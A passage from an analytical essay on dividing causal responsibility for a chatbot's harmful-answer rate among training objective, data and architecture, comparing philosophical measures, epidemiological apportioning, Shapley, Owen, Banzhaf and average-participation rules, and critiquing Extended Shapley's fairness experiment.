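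Kaiserman (2017), in *Partial Liability*, gives a numerical example in which a driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm together cause a crash. If the probability of a crash is 0.9 given the drunkenness and background conditions, and 0.2 given the rainstorm and background conditions, their contributions are

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.82 and 0.2 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.18.

These contributions add up to 1, unlike Northcott's strengths. They measure how close each factor came to being sufficient for the outcome.

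In Case 1, however, each factor produces a rate of 0% when the other two are in their reference versions, so the calculation becomes 0 / 0, which has no value. We could instead treat the other two factors as background and let their versions vary at random. Suppose the harmful objective appears in 90% of runs, and the harmful data and the large network each appear in half of them, all independently. The average rate is then 10% in runs with the harmful objective, 18% in runs with the harmful data and 18% in runs with the large network. Dividing each by their total of 46 gives contributions of about 22%, 39% and 39%. But these contributions depend on how common each version is, which is the same problem we had with variance.

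Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees make another proposal, which builds on the NESS test. They agree that within a single sufficient set, no necessary element is more of a cause than another. But an outcome may have several sufficient sets, and one factor can be necessary to more of them than another is. For each factor, they therefore count the sufficient sets that would stop being sufficient without it, and divide by the total of these counts for all factors.

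Case 1 has only one sufficient set, which contains all three factors, so each receives 1/3. In Case 2 the answer depends on the outcome:

| Outcome to explain in Case 2 | Objective | Data | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some harmful answers | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A rate above 15% | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A rate of 40% | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

These numbers are proper shares, and the network's share is sensible when it plays no part. But the equal thirds in Case 1 come from listing three factors. Suppose the harmful objective consists of two separate choices, rewarding pleasing answers and leaving out a penalty for false claims, and the harm needs both. Each of the four factors then gets 1/4, and the objective's total rises from 1/3 to 1/2, although the chatbot is the same. Braham and van Hees deliberately count this way. If a harm needs three toxins and one firm dumps two of them, they assign that firm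 2/3 of the causal contribution. That may be reasonable for toxins, but there is no obvious way to count the choices in a training program.

### The case against degrees

Philosophers care about such measures partly because of the ethics of war. Some theorists hold that civilians are not liable to attack because they contribute very little to an unjust war, as Sartorio explains in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*. Beebee and Kaiserman point out in *Causal Contribution in War* that this view needs a theory of causal contribution, and they propose one. Sartorio, however, denies that causation comes in degrees.

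Baron and colleagues also reject degrees of causation, because the rival measures track different things. When lightning starts a forest fire, the oxygen is more necessary than the lightning, because a careless smoker might have started the fire anyway. But the lightning is much closer to sufficient, since forests always contain oxygen and rarely burn. Each measure tracks something real, and Baron and colleagues see no reason to call one of them *the* degree of causation.

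They suggest dropping the notion and stating the underlying facts. In Case 2, we could say that replacing the data would lower the rate by 40 points and replacing the objective would lower it by 30, instead of calling the data "more of a cause" than the objective. This loses no information, and it leaves open which fact matters for a given purpose.

Someone might still hope to combine the measures into one overall ranking. Baron and colleagues reply with a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which applies whenever there are at least three items to rank. No method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

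- It works for every possible set of rankings.
- It puts one item above another whenever all the rankings do.
- It compares two items without regard to how a third is ranked.
- It does not let one ranking always decide.

This argument is weaker than the previous one, because Arrow's theorem assumes we know only the order of the items. Measures of causal strength also give sizes, and we can average sizes if they share a scale. But to put them on one scale, someone would have to decide how many percentage points of harm equal one sufficient set, and nothing about the chatbot determines that.

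The objection also does not rule out some divisions. In an example from Sartorio, three people each release ten liters of toxic liquid into a lake, but one person's liquid evaporates and only a drop of it arrives. Baron and colleagues accept that someone whose ten liters all arrived caused more of the pollution than the person whose liquid mostly evaporated. They deny only that someone whose ten liters all arrived was "more of a cause" of it. The pollution can be divided because it comes in separable parts, like the bricks in the first wall.

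### Smoking and asbestos

Statisticians have developed a way to calculate each cause's share of responsibility when causes interact. In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) consider a worker who smoked, was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. In their figures, the risk of lung cancer is 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both.

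The but-for effects overlap here too. If neither exposure ever prevents cancer, about 85% of cancers among workers with both exposures would not have occurred without smoking, and about 79% would not have occurred without asbestos, which adds up to 164%.

Luo and colleagues instead sort the cancers by what would have happened to the same person under other exposures. Their simplest rule then assigns responsibility for each type:

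| Type of cancer | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both exposures | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Needs smoking only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Needs asbestos only | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Either exposure is enough | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Would occur anyway | 0% | 0% | 100% |

No one can observe a worker's type, and the four risks do not fully determine how common each type is. The proportion of cancers that need both exposures could be anywhere from 66.74% to 78.94%. Even so, the rule gives exact average shares of 51.77% for smoking, 45.57% for asbestos and 2.66% for background factors such as genetic susceptibility.

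The uncertainty does not affect the shares. If we replaced one smoking-only cancer and one asbestos-only cancer with one that needs both exposures and one that either exposure alone would cause, the risks would be the same. The rule would still give smoking the equivalent of one whole cancer from the pair, and asbestos the same.

Exact shares require three conditions. First, the exposed and unexposed groups must not differ in other ways that affect the risk (no confounding). Second, neither exposure can ever prevent the disease (monotonicity). Third, the rule must give each factor the same total across the two types in which the exposures are interchangeable or jointly necessary as across the two in which a single exposure is responsible. If only the third condition fails, the risks give only upper and lower bounds on the shares.

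In this example, the incomplete data leave bounds only about one percentage point wide, but the choice among three rules moves smoking's share by almost 30 points. A rule that is harsher on smoking gives it between 61.15% and 62.37%. A rule that is harsher on workplace exposure gives smoking between 40.20% and 41.42%. A third rule, which satisfies the balance condition but assigns more to background vulnerability, gives smoking exactly 32.55%. Luo and colleagues leave how to choose a rule outside the scope of their paper.

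A developer could apply the same method to the objective and the data in Case 2, keeping the large network. Controlled retraining would deal with confounding, because the developer decides which objective and data each run uses. Monotonicity is less certain, since a reward for pleasing users might prevent some harmful answers while causing others. If monotonicity holds, 10 of every 40 harmful answers need only the harmful data, and the other 30 need the harmful objective as well. Splitting those 30 equally gives the data 25 answers, or 62.5%, and the objective 15, or 37.5%. The Shapley value, a general rule for dividing interactions, gives the same split.

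In this case we can calculate the proportion of every type from the rates, with no statistical uncertainty. But it doesn't follow from the rates that we must split the 30 answers equally. The data's share of the harm would be 25% if we assigned all 30 to the objective, and 100% if we assigned all 30 to the data. In Case 1, where every harmful answer needs both, the data's share could be anything from 0% to 100%.

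## What does the Shapley value divide, and what fixes its answer?

The Shapley value is the best-known rule for dividing an outcome among factors that interact. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to estimate what a player could expect from playing a game, as Hart (2008) explains in *Shapley Value*. Researchers now use it to explain the predictions of machine-learning models, and some scholars propose using it to divide blame or damages.

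### Averaging over orders

The Shapley value applies to cooperative games. Such a game has a set of players and a number for every group of players, which measures what that group achieves without the rest. For the chatbot, the players are the objective, the data and the architecture. The number v(S) is the harmful-answer rate when the factors in group S are in their harmful versions and the others are in their reference versions. The table of eight chatbots lists all these numbers.

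Bax (2019), in *Computing a Data Dividend*, imagines a jigsaw puzzle that is worth something only when complete. If we paid for each piece according to the value it added on arrival, the last piece would earn everything, and people would hide pieces. Shapley instead averaged each piece's added value over every possible order. Each piece comes last equally often, so all the pieces earn the same.

Case 1 works like the puzzle. If we start with the three reference versions and switch to the harmful versions one at a time, the rate stays at 0% until the last switch, when it jumps to 40%. Each factor comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the 40 points, or 13.3.

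In Case 2 the amounts vary more:

| Order of switching | Objective adds | Data add | Architecture adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| O, D, A | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| O, A, D | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| D, O, A | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| D, A, O | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| A, O, D | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| A, D, O | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 11.7 | 21.7 | 6.7 |

Before rounding, the averages add up to exactly 40. The usual formula gives the same result without listing the orders. The share of factor i is

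φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of factors and the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i. The second bracket is what i adds to the group. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. With three factors, this probability is 1/3 if S is empty or contains both of the other factors, and 1/6 if it contains one of them. For the objective in Case 2, the formula gives

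1/3 × 0 + 1/6 × 10 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/3 × 30 = 11.7.

*Feature Importance* (2023), a critical comparison of such measures, describes their results as hard to interpret, with the question "What does a Shapley value of 7.2 mean?" In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), Shapley gave a literal interpretation, describing the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". That is clear enough, but it does not predict the result of any particular change. In Case 2, cleaning the data would lower the rate by 40 points, although the data's Shapley value is only 21.7.

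### The four axioms

Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four conditions, or axioms. For training factors they mean the following:

- **Null player:** A factor that never changes the rate gets nothing. The architecture would get zero if the large and small networks had equal rates with every combination of objective and data.
- **Efficiency:** The shares add up to the whole difference between the actual chatbot and the one with only reference versions. That difference is 40 points here. If the all-reference chatbot had a rate of 5%, there would be 35 points to divide.
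- **Symmetry:** Two factors get equal shares if they always add the same amount to any group that contains neither of them.
- **Linearity:** If we count harmful medical answers and harmful financial answers separately, each factor's shares of the two add up to its share of the total.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out why these conditions leave only one answer. We can build any game by adding and subtracting simple games in which some group of players is jointly necessary. In each simple game, the null player axiom gives nothing to players outside the group, while efficiency and symmetry force an equal split inside it. Linearity then lets us add the results. In Case 2, 10 points need only the data, 10 need the data and the objective, and 20 need all three factors:

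- Data: 10 + 10/2 + 20/3 = 21.7
- Objective: 10/2 + 20/3 = 11.7
- Architecture: 20/3 = 6.7

Unlike the but-for reductions, the Shapley value counts the overlapping points only once, and it splits them equally.

Linearity is the axiom people have doubted most. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, quote a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent" as the other axioms. Without it, the remaining axioms would also allow a rule that gives nothing to factors that never matter and splits the total equally among the rest. Under that rule, every factor in Case 2 would get 13.3 points, even though the data can do harm alone and the network cannot.

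*Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) defends linearity with a pollution example in which firms A and B ruin one fish farm, and firms B and C ruin another. Each firm should pay the same total whether a court hears the two cases together or separately, and linearity guarantees this.

The axiom can also be replaced. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) relies on a 1985 theorem by the economist Peyton Young, which uses strong monotonicity in place of linearity and the null player axiom. Strong monotonicity requires that if a factor adds at least as much to every group in one situation as in another, its share in the first must be at least as large as in the second. Suppose the harmful-answer rate were 20% with all three harmful versions and 0% otherwise. By symmetry and efficiency, the architecture would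 get 6.7 points. In Case 2 the architecture makes the same contributions, adding 20 points to the objective and data together and nothing to any other group. Its share must therefore be 6.7 points again, which rules out the equal split of 13.3.

I think this is the better defense, since it asks only that a factor's share depend on the difference the factor makes.

### How the reference version changes the shares

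The axioms apply only after someone has filled in the table, and the table depends on the reference versions. Suppose that in Case 1 the company considers a different alternative objective, which still gives a 30% rate with the harmful data and the large network. All the other rates stay the same. The objective still adds something only when it comes last, but now it adds 10 points instead of 40, so its share falls from 13.3 to 3.3. With an alternative that would have done even more harm, its share becomes negative:

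| Rate with the alternative objective, harmful data and large network | Objective | Data | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| 50% | −3.3 | 21.7 | 21.7 |

The company's chatbot is the same in every row.

Researchers who explain individual predictions have the same difficulty. Their players are a model's inputs, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and they must choose what replaces an "absent" input. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that the common choices give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless." In one test, their diabetes model ignored seven of its ten inputs, but a popular method, which averages predictions over patients who share the known inputs, still gave shares to those seven. This can happen when an ignored input is correlated with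 one the model uses.

Their solution is to name one baseline and take the value of every absent input from it. Inputs the model ignores then get zero credit, and the axioms again single out one method. But this doesn't settle which baseline to use, and *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) finds none of the usual candidates more broadly applicable than the others.

A developer who retrains the chatbot avoids part of this trouble. Kumar and colleagues point out that swapping inputs one at a time can produce impossible cases, such as a third input that should be the product of the first two but isn't. The model learned nothing about such cases, so we can learn little from its outputs on them. But someone could actually train and test each of the developer's eight chatbots.

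Retraining doesn't determine which reference versions to use, though. Kumar and colleagues suggest reading a set of shares as an answer to the question "Why this outcome rather than that one?" A company could reasonably use last year's objective as its reference to ask why the new chatbot is worse than the old one, and a critic could also reasonably use the safest known objective to ask why the company didn't do better.

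### How the list of factors changes the shares

The shares also depend on what we count as one factor. Suppose the data in Case 1 consist of two datasets, both necessary for the harm. There are now four necessary factors, and each gets 10 points. The data's total rises from 13.3 to 20 points, or from a third of the harm to half, just as splitting the objective raised its total under Braham and van Hees's measure.

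If either dataset is enough, as with the forum posts and blog articles, splitting the data lowers its total instead of raising it. Each dataset gets 3.3 points, for a total of 6.7, while the objective and the network get 16.7 each. Kumar and colleagues found the same problem with duplicated inputs. Two auditors could examine the same model for discrimination and report different numbers if one treated a sensitive input and its exact copy as two players and the other treated them as one.

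The Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups, can correct for this. As *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes it, the calculation is the same except that it uses only those orders in which the members of a group follow one another. If we group the two datasets, the data come last in a third of the remaining orders, whichever way the datasets combine:

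| Data in Case 1 | Data's total, Shapley value | Data's total, Owen value |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Two datasets, both necessary | 20 | 13.3 |
| Two datasets, either sufficient | 6.7 | 13.3 |

With this correction, when both datasets are necessary, the objective gets 13.3 points and each dataset gets 6.7, even though all three play the same part in the table. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) accordingly lists the Owen value as meeting the efficiency and null player axioms but not symmetry.

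Someone also has to choose the groups. If we group the objective with the architecture, because both belong to the learning algorithm, the data get 20 points in Case 1 and the other two get 10 each. The data are then responsible for half the harm because we divided the situation into "algorithm and data" instead of "objective, architecture and data". Naudot and colleagues warn that changing the groups changes the game, so we can't directly compare scores from different groupings. If we instead kept the three factors separate and added the company's electricity supply as a fourth necessary factor, every share in Case 1 would fall to 10 points.

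Grouping makes sense when there is a reason for it that does not depend on the result, such as one supplier having sold both datasets. Without such a reason, anyone who wants the data to look less important can choose a list that makes it look that way.

### Whether the order should matter

Developers make their choices in sequence, so averaging over all orders seems less natural here than it does for a jigsaw puzzle. Suppose the company chose the network, then collected the data, then set the objective. If we used only that order, the objective would get all 40 points in Case 1. In Case 2 the network would get 0, the data 10 and the objective 30.

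This has the same flaw as giving the credit to the last piece of the puzzle. It also treats the order in which the company chose the factors as the order in which they act, when all three act together throughout training. The order of choice is not evidence of their effects, so there is a good case for treating all orders equally.

The case is weaker when one factor shapes another. Some developers train a reward model on human comparisons of answers and then use its scores as the objective, so their data partly determine their objective. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Christopher Frye and others to keep only the orders that put causes before their effects. If the data must come before the objective, three orders remain:

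| Orders used | Objective | Data | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, all orders | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Case 1, data before objective | 26.7 | 0 | 13.3 |
| Case 2, all orders | 11.7 | 21.7 | 6.7 |
| Case 2, data before objective | 23.3 | 10 | 6.7 |

In Case 1 the data can no longer come last, so they get none of the responsibility, even though cleaning them would end the harm. Frye's group had wanted to credit the earlier factor when a later one only repeats its information. The method does this when either factor alone is enough, but it favors the later factor when both are necessary. Kumar and colleagues consider the method's sensitivity to such prior knowledge a significant limitation.

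### Is the equal split in Case 1 a discovery?

The company has to train and test models to find out that all three factors in Case 1 are necessary. Once it knows this, it needs no further evidence to divide the harm equally. Efficiency and symmetry give the same equal split for any three jointly necessary factors, such as the match, oxygen and dry wood in a fire.

Kumar and colleagues show that an equal split can reveal little about the inputs. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs that vary independently around an average of zero. If the inputs are 100 and 0.1, the prediction is 10 and each input gets 5. Each would also get 5 if the inputs were 2 and 5. A product, like the area of a rectangle, has no part that comes from one factor alone, so the Shapley value divides it evenly.

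Symmetry is not arbitrary, however. If nothing in the table distinguishes the objective from the data, giving them unequal shares requires a reason from outside the table. Often there is one. For example, the company may have known that the data were dangerous, or it may have been able to change the objective easily. Some legal scholars use weighted Shapley values to account for such differences. An equal split is a reasonable convention when we have no such reasons or have decided to ignore the ones we have.

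Case 2 contains more evidence because, in every comparable situation, the data add at least as much as the objective, and the objective adds at least as much as the architecture. The ranking therefore comes from the rates, but the exact share of 21.7 points also depends on splitting the interactions equally.

### Is there a fixed total to divide?

Friedenberg and Halpern defend the Shapley value as a way to divide blame, and say that efficiency, the requirement that the shares add up to the group's total blame, "essentially encapsulates what we are trying to do". They describe 100 fishermen who share a lake where the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. All 100 overfish, so no fisherman could have saved the fish alone. Judging each one separately therefore leaves almost no blame for anyone, although the group is clearly to blame if it could easily have coordinated. Efficiency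 avoids this result because it divides all of the group's blame among the fishermen.

Ferey and Dehez give a more practical reason. When several people injure someone, the victim is owed a definite sum, and efficiency means the victim receives exactly that sum. In one of their examples, a pond becomes lethal to salmon above 75 units of poison. One firm releases 50 units and two others release 30 each. The but-for test would hold only the largest polluter liable, because the pond becomes lethal only if that firm and at least one of the others pollute it. The Shapley value assigns the largest polluter two thirds of the damages and each smaller firm one sixth.

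Kumar and colleagues object to the same kind of division in a case where nobody has to pay. In their example, a species of beetle grows long wings only if the temperature is right and it has at least one of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, the Shapley shares are again two thirds for the temperature and one sixth for each mutation. But these shares usually don't help someone who asks why the beetle's wings are long. That person wants to hear about the temperature, because the beetle needed it and did not need either particular mutation.

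The philosopher David Cooper went further in 1968, in an argument that Friedenberg and Halpern recount. A stew's flavor comes from the way its ingredients combine, and no ingredient is responsible for a particular amount of it. Cooper thought a group's blame could work the same way. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that he would probably reject efficiency.

Efficiency is the weak point in using the axioms to show that causal responsibility is divisible, because it requires the shares to add up to the whole, which Cooper and Lewontin deny. Sundararajan and Najmi describe efficiency as part of how we frame the problem, which seems right. A court has a sum to divide because the law requires someone to pay it, whereas a 40% rate of harmful answers is a total only in the sense that we can subtract one rate from another.

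The efficiency axiom can also hide an assumption about what counts as a player. Yona and colleagues note that if only training examples are players, the axiom assigns all of a model's performance to the data. Their method, Extended Shapley, therefore makes the algorithm a player too.

Other rules, such as the Banzhaf value, give up efficiency. The Banzhaf value averages what a factor adds to every group, giving each group the same weight. In Case 1 it gives each factor 10 points, which leaves 10 of the 40 unassigned. It can also assign too much. Suppose three people lean on a parked car, and any two of them are enough to push it off a mountain. Each person makes the difference in two of the four combinations of the other two pushing or not, so each is assigned half the harm, and the shares add up to one and a half times the harm.

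Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, found another reason to relax efficiency. They wanted a rule that never increases an agent's blame when that agent switches to behavior that works at least as well and the other agents don't change theirs. They proved that no rule can guarantee this while meeting the efficiency, symmetry and null player conditions.

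A change to Case 2 shows how the Shapley value fails their test. Suppose the company adopts a new objective that lowers the chatbot's rate from 40% to 37%, but would raise the rate from 20% to 40% with the small network and the harmful data. The objective's share rises from 11.7 to 14 points, even though the chatbot the company uses has become safer. A team judged by this rule would have a reason to keep the worse objective.

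Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise called average participation. For every group of factors, it takes the reduction in harm from replacing the whole group, splits it equally among the members that ever make a difference, and averages over the groups. It meets a weaker version of their condition and never assigns more than the total harm.

| Rule applied to Case 2 | Objective | Data | Architecture | Sum |
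|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for reduction | 30 | 40 | 20 | 90 |
| Shapley value | 11.7 | 21.7 | 6.7 | 40 |
| Banzhaf value | 10 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| Average participation | 11.2 | 13.3 | 9.8 | 34.3 |

All four rules rank the data first and the architecture last. The gaps between the factors differ from rule to rule, and only the Shapley value divides exactly 40 points. Average participation leaves 5.7 points of the harm unassigned.

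## What happened when a Shapley split was computed between an algorithm and its data?

Yona and colleagues posted Extended Shapley, their method for dividing responsibility between a learning algorithm and its training data, in 2019 and revised it in 2021. In their fairness experiment, a classifier was 22.9 percentage points more accurate for one group than for another, and the method assigned 22.1 of those points to the algorithm and the rest to the data. The result depends heavily on the baseline and on what the method substitutes for missing data, so it supports LeCun's critics less than it appears to.

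### Why valuing data alone gives the data everything

Extended Shapley builds on Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou (2019) introduced in *What is your data worth?* The players are the training examples, and v(S) is the performance of the model that a fixed algorithm produces from the examples in S. Each example's value is its Shapley share of the full model's performance. Ghorbani and Zou used these values to find mislabeled examples, which tend to score low. They also compared 22 health centers that supplied patient records to the UK Biobank, a medical database, and found that Nottingham's records made colon cancer predictions worse. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) describes the method as an increasingly standard tool for judging data quality.

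Because the examples' values add up to the model's whole performance, the algorithm gets no credit, whatever an experiment finds. Yona and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers often assume the opposite when they compare a new algorithm with an old one on a standard dataset and credit the whole difference to the new algorithm.

### The algorithm as one more player

Yona and colleagues first consider making both the algorithm, A, and a baseline algorithm, B, players alongside the data. But a developer could then submit a copy of B under a new name and receive half of the two algorithms' credit for no work. They therefore make only A a player. Whenever A is absent, B trains on the data instead, so B is A's reference version. The algorithm's share is

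φ_A = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S|)! / (n + 1)! ] × [ v_A(S) − v_B(S) ],

where n is the number of training examples and the sum runs over every subset S of them, including the empty set and the full dataset. The first bracket gives every size of training set the same total weight, 1/(n + 1). We can therefore calculate the share like this:

1. For each size from 0 to n, take all the training sets of that size.
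2. Train A and B on each one, and subtract B's result from A's.
3. Average the differences for each size, then average over the sizes.

On a graph of performance against the number of examples, the algorithm's share is proportional to the area between the curves for A and B. The rest of A's final performance is attributed to the data.

Suppose there are two training examples and the baseline never does harm. The algorithm produces a harm of 0 with no examples, 6 on average with one, and 24 with both. The algorithm's share is (0 + 6 + 24) / 3 = 10, and the data get the other 14. The data's share is thus the harm with the full dataset minus the average harm over all dataset sizes.

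A dataset of 1,000 examples has far too many subsets to try them all, so Yona and colleagues add examples in randomly sampled orders and stop once further examples barely change the result.

### Disease prediction

In one experiment, Yona and colleagues used 1,000 UK Biobank records for each of three cancers to predict who would develop the disease. They compared a random forest, which combines many decision trees, with a baseline of logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs. Logistic regression was more accurate for ovarian cancer (71.9% against 69.0%), and the two were almost equal for lung cancer. Yet the random forest had a positive Extended Shapley value for all three cancers, because it did better on smaller training sets.

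Yona and colleagues conclude that the data deserve some of the credit for logistic regression's final accuracy. That is reasonable when comparing how well the algorithms perform with little data, but a hospital that already has all 1,000 records should still choose logistic regression for ovarian cancer.

### Splitting a loss caused by wrong labels

Another example has a fifth of the training points mislabeled. The baseline can only separate the two classes with a straight line, which is the correct boundary here, so it scores 100% on correctly labeled test data. Algorithm A is flexible enough to fit the wrong labels and scores 80%. This 20-point loss occurs only when the wrong labels and the flexible algorithm are combined. Yona and colleagues report that Extended Shapley assigns less than the full 20 points to the algorithm and the remainder to the data.

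We can recompute the split from the paper's assumptions. The points form three groups: the mislabeled fifth and two correctly labeled groups of equal size. A does worse than B only if the training set includes at least one point from every group. If each group is one player, the algorithm causes the loss only when it comes last among the four players, so its share is 0.2 / 4 = 0.05. If each point is a player, the algorithm only has to come after at least one point from each group, which becomes almost certain as the number of points grows.

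| Players on the data side | Algorithm's share of the loss | Data's share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 10 points | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 100 points | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The proportion of wrong labels is the same in every row. The data's share shrinks because points in the same group can substitute for one another. Splitting the data into two datasets lowered its total share for the same reason when either dataset was sufficient.

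### Where the 22.1 points come from

For the fairness experiment, Yona and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to classify faces as male or female. Of the 1,000 training photographs, 21% showed women and 5% showed Black people. They tested the model on 800 photographs chosen to represent both sexes and different skin colors equally. Its overall accuracy was 94%, but it was 22.9 percentage points more accurate for white men than for Black women.

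The baseline was a classifier with no gap between groups, whatever its training data. Yona and colleagues' example is a classifier that gives the same answer for every face. This appears to be a mistake, because a classifier that always answers "male" is right about every man and wrong about every woman, a gap of 100 points. A classifier that guessed by coin flip would have no gap on average. The mistake doesn't affect the 22.1 figure, which requires only that the baseline's gap be zero.

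With such a baseline, the algorithm's share is its gap averaged over all training set sizes. A share of 22.1 points means the classifier was, on average, about as uneven with fewer photographs as with all 1,000. The data's share, 0.8 points, is the final gap minus this average.

A random sample of a dataset that is 21% female is also about 21% female, on average, whether it contains 100 photographs or 900. The method therefore varies the amount of data but leaves the skew roughly the same. If the gap were 22.9 points at every size except zero, the algorithm's share would be 22.9 × 1000/1001, or about 22.88 points, and the data's share would be about 0.02. The split would be the same even if a balanced dataset would have removed the gap completely.

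Case 1 shows how misleading this can be. We can treat the chatbot's objective and network as one algorithm and assume that any random sample of its 1,000 contaminated examples produces the same 40% rate as the whole dataset. Extended Shapley would then give the data 0.04 of the 40 points, even though cleaning the data would end the harm. Using the cleaned dataset as the reference version instead would give the data 20 points.

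Yona and colleagues conclude that the biased training set was responsible for the gap "to a much smaller extent" than the algorithm. This does not follow, because their own test for blaming data is to compare the training set with a more representative one, and the experiment never did so. Positive and negative values also partly cancel in the data's total, since photographs of men widened the gap and photographs of Black women did the most to reduce it.

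Ghorbani and Zou had already changed the data for a similar classifier, using the same two face collections. They removed the photographs with negative values, all of which were of men, and gave more weight to the most valuable ones. This raised accuracy from 84.1% to 91.5%. These figures measure overall accuracy rather than the gap between groups, and reweighting the examples also changes the loss function. Still, the improvement makes it hard to believe that the composition of the data hardly mattered.

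The split would also be very different with another baseline or way of counting players. The second and third rows below are calculations from the published figures, and the third uses an invented baseline.

| Baseline and players | Algorithm | Data |
|---|---|---|
| No gap, 1,000 photographs as players | 22.1 | 0.8 |
| No gap, all photographs as one player | 11.45 | 11.45 |
| Gap of 20 points with any photographs, 1,000 players | 2.1 | 20.8 |

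In the second row, the algorithm comes either before or after the whole dataset. The method sets the gap to zero when there are no data, so the average is (0 + 22.9) / 2.

Yona and colleagues caution that they measured only fairness, not accuracy, so a fair but useless classifier could serve as their baseline. If reducing the fairness gap always made the classifier less accurate overall, they expect that the algorithm would get a smaller share under a measure combining fairness and accuracy. They also acknowledge that the method's modeling assumptions may have limitations.

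### What a three-way split would need

"Algorithm" in these experiments covers both objective and architecture. In the face experiment it also includes some data. The logistic regression model's input was 128 numbers that a neural network had computed from each photograph, and that network was trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Any bias the network learned from those celebrity photographs counts toward the algorithm's 22.1 points.

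We could isolate the objective by using a baseline with the same architecture and a different objective. A second comparison could isolate the architecture, but we can't combine the two results. In Case 1, a split between the objective and the data gives each 20 points if the network stays large. A split between the network and the data also gives each 20 points if the objective stays harmful. The three factors would then have a total of 60 points, but there are only 40 to divide.

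The training objective, architecture and data therefore all have to be players in the same calculation, each with its own reference version. For the face classifier, the reference versions could be a loss that penalizes gaps between groups, a different network for processing the photographs, and 1,000 photographs balanced across groups. The developer would train all eight combinations, preferably with several random seeds, and judge them by the same test even when the training objective changes, so that the results are comparable. Training eight logistic regression models takes little compute, but replacing the network that processes the photographs could mean training a new one.

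Wever, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) do something similar in *HyperSHAP*, but only for an algorithm's settings, some of which describe its architecture. They start from a reference configuration, switch every subset of settings to the values under study, and calculate Shapley values from the results. They also report interactions separately, which shows how much of a setting's share comes from its combination with others. In their tests, individual settings and small combinations explained most of the improvement. The dataset stays fixed in each comparison, so using the method to divide responsibility between algorithm and data would require adding the dataset as a player.

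Reporting interactions would probably matter for fairness. *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024), a study of programs that pick out unusual faces, found that the programs rarely treated the same group unfairly every time. The unfairness came from the interaction between the data and the algorithm.

### Later evidence on such splits

Naggita and LaChance (2025) mention Extended Shapley only in passing in *A Case for Data Valuation Transparency via DValCards*, but their criticism of Data Shapley also applies to the values Extended Shapley gives individual examples. They deleted some entries from nine datasets and filled the gaps using 12 common methods. The choice of method changed which examples counted as valuable. For one dataset, the rankings under two of the methods had a correlation of only 0.32, where 1 means identical order. They also found that the values can favor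 the larger class, so discarding low-value examples can make a dataset less balanced. Ghorbani and Zou's face experiment had the opposite result because they calculated the values using a balanced test set.

Another Shapley split concerns credit for progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a formula to the published results of 231 language models and divided the improvement between older and newer ones among four factors. Two are increases in size: more parameters and more data. The other two are improvements in how efficiently models use their parameters and data. The shares for the same 2018 transformer, the architecture behind today's chatbots, depend on which older model it replaces:

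| Older model | More parameters | More data | Parameter efficiency | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 recurrent network | 40.8% | 26.3% | 3.7% | 29.2% |
| 2016 LSTM | 79.3% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 18.1% |

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested such improvements by training models. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that a modern transformer would need 21.7 times less computation than an LSTM, an older design, to perform equally well, but the measured gain from all the changes together was 7.9 times. The transformer's advantage also grew with the amount of computation, from 7.9 times at one level of performance to 29 times at a more demanding one. This is a problem for any method that averages over training-set sizes, as Extended Shapley does. It gives half the weight to training sets less than half the size of the real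 one, so the average may reveal little about the model people actually use.

Ho and colleagues also report that their data efficiency category is ambiguous. When a newer model needs less data, their formula cannot separate improvements in the data from improvements in how the algorithm uses it.

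## Where does the objective end and the data begin?

To split responsibility between the objective and the data, we have to tell them apart, but we can often move part of a training setup from one to the other and still get the same model.

### Weights, copies and penalties

Training usually minimizes a model's average loss. If p(x) is the proportion of the dataset that consists of example x, and ℓ(x) is the model's loss on that example, the average is

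Σ p(x) ℓ(x).

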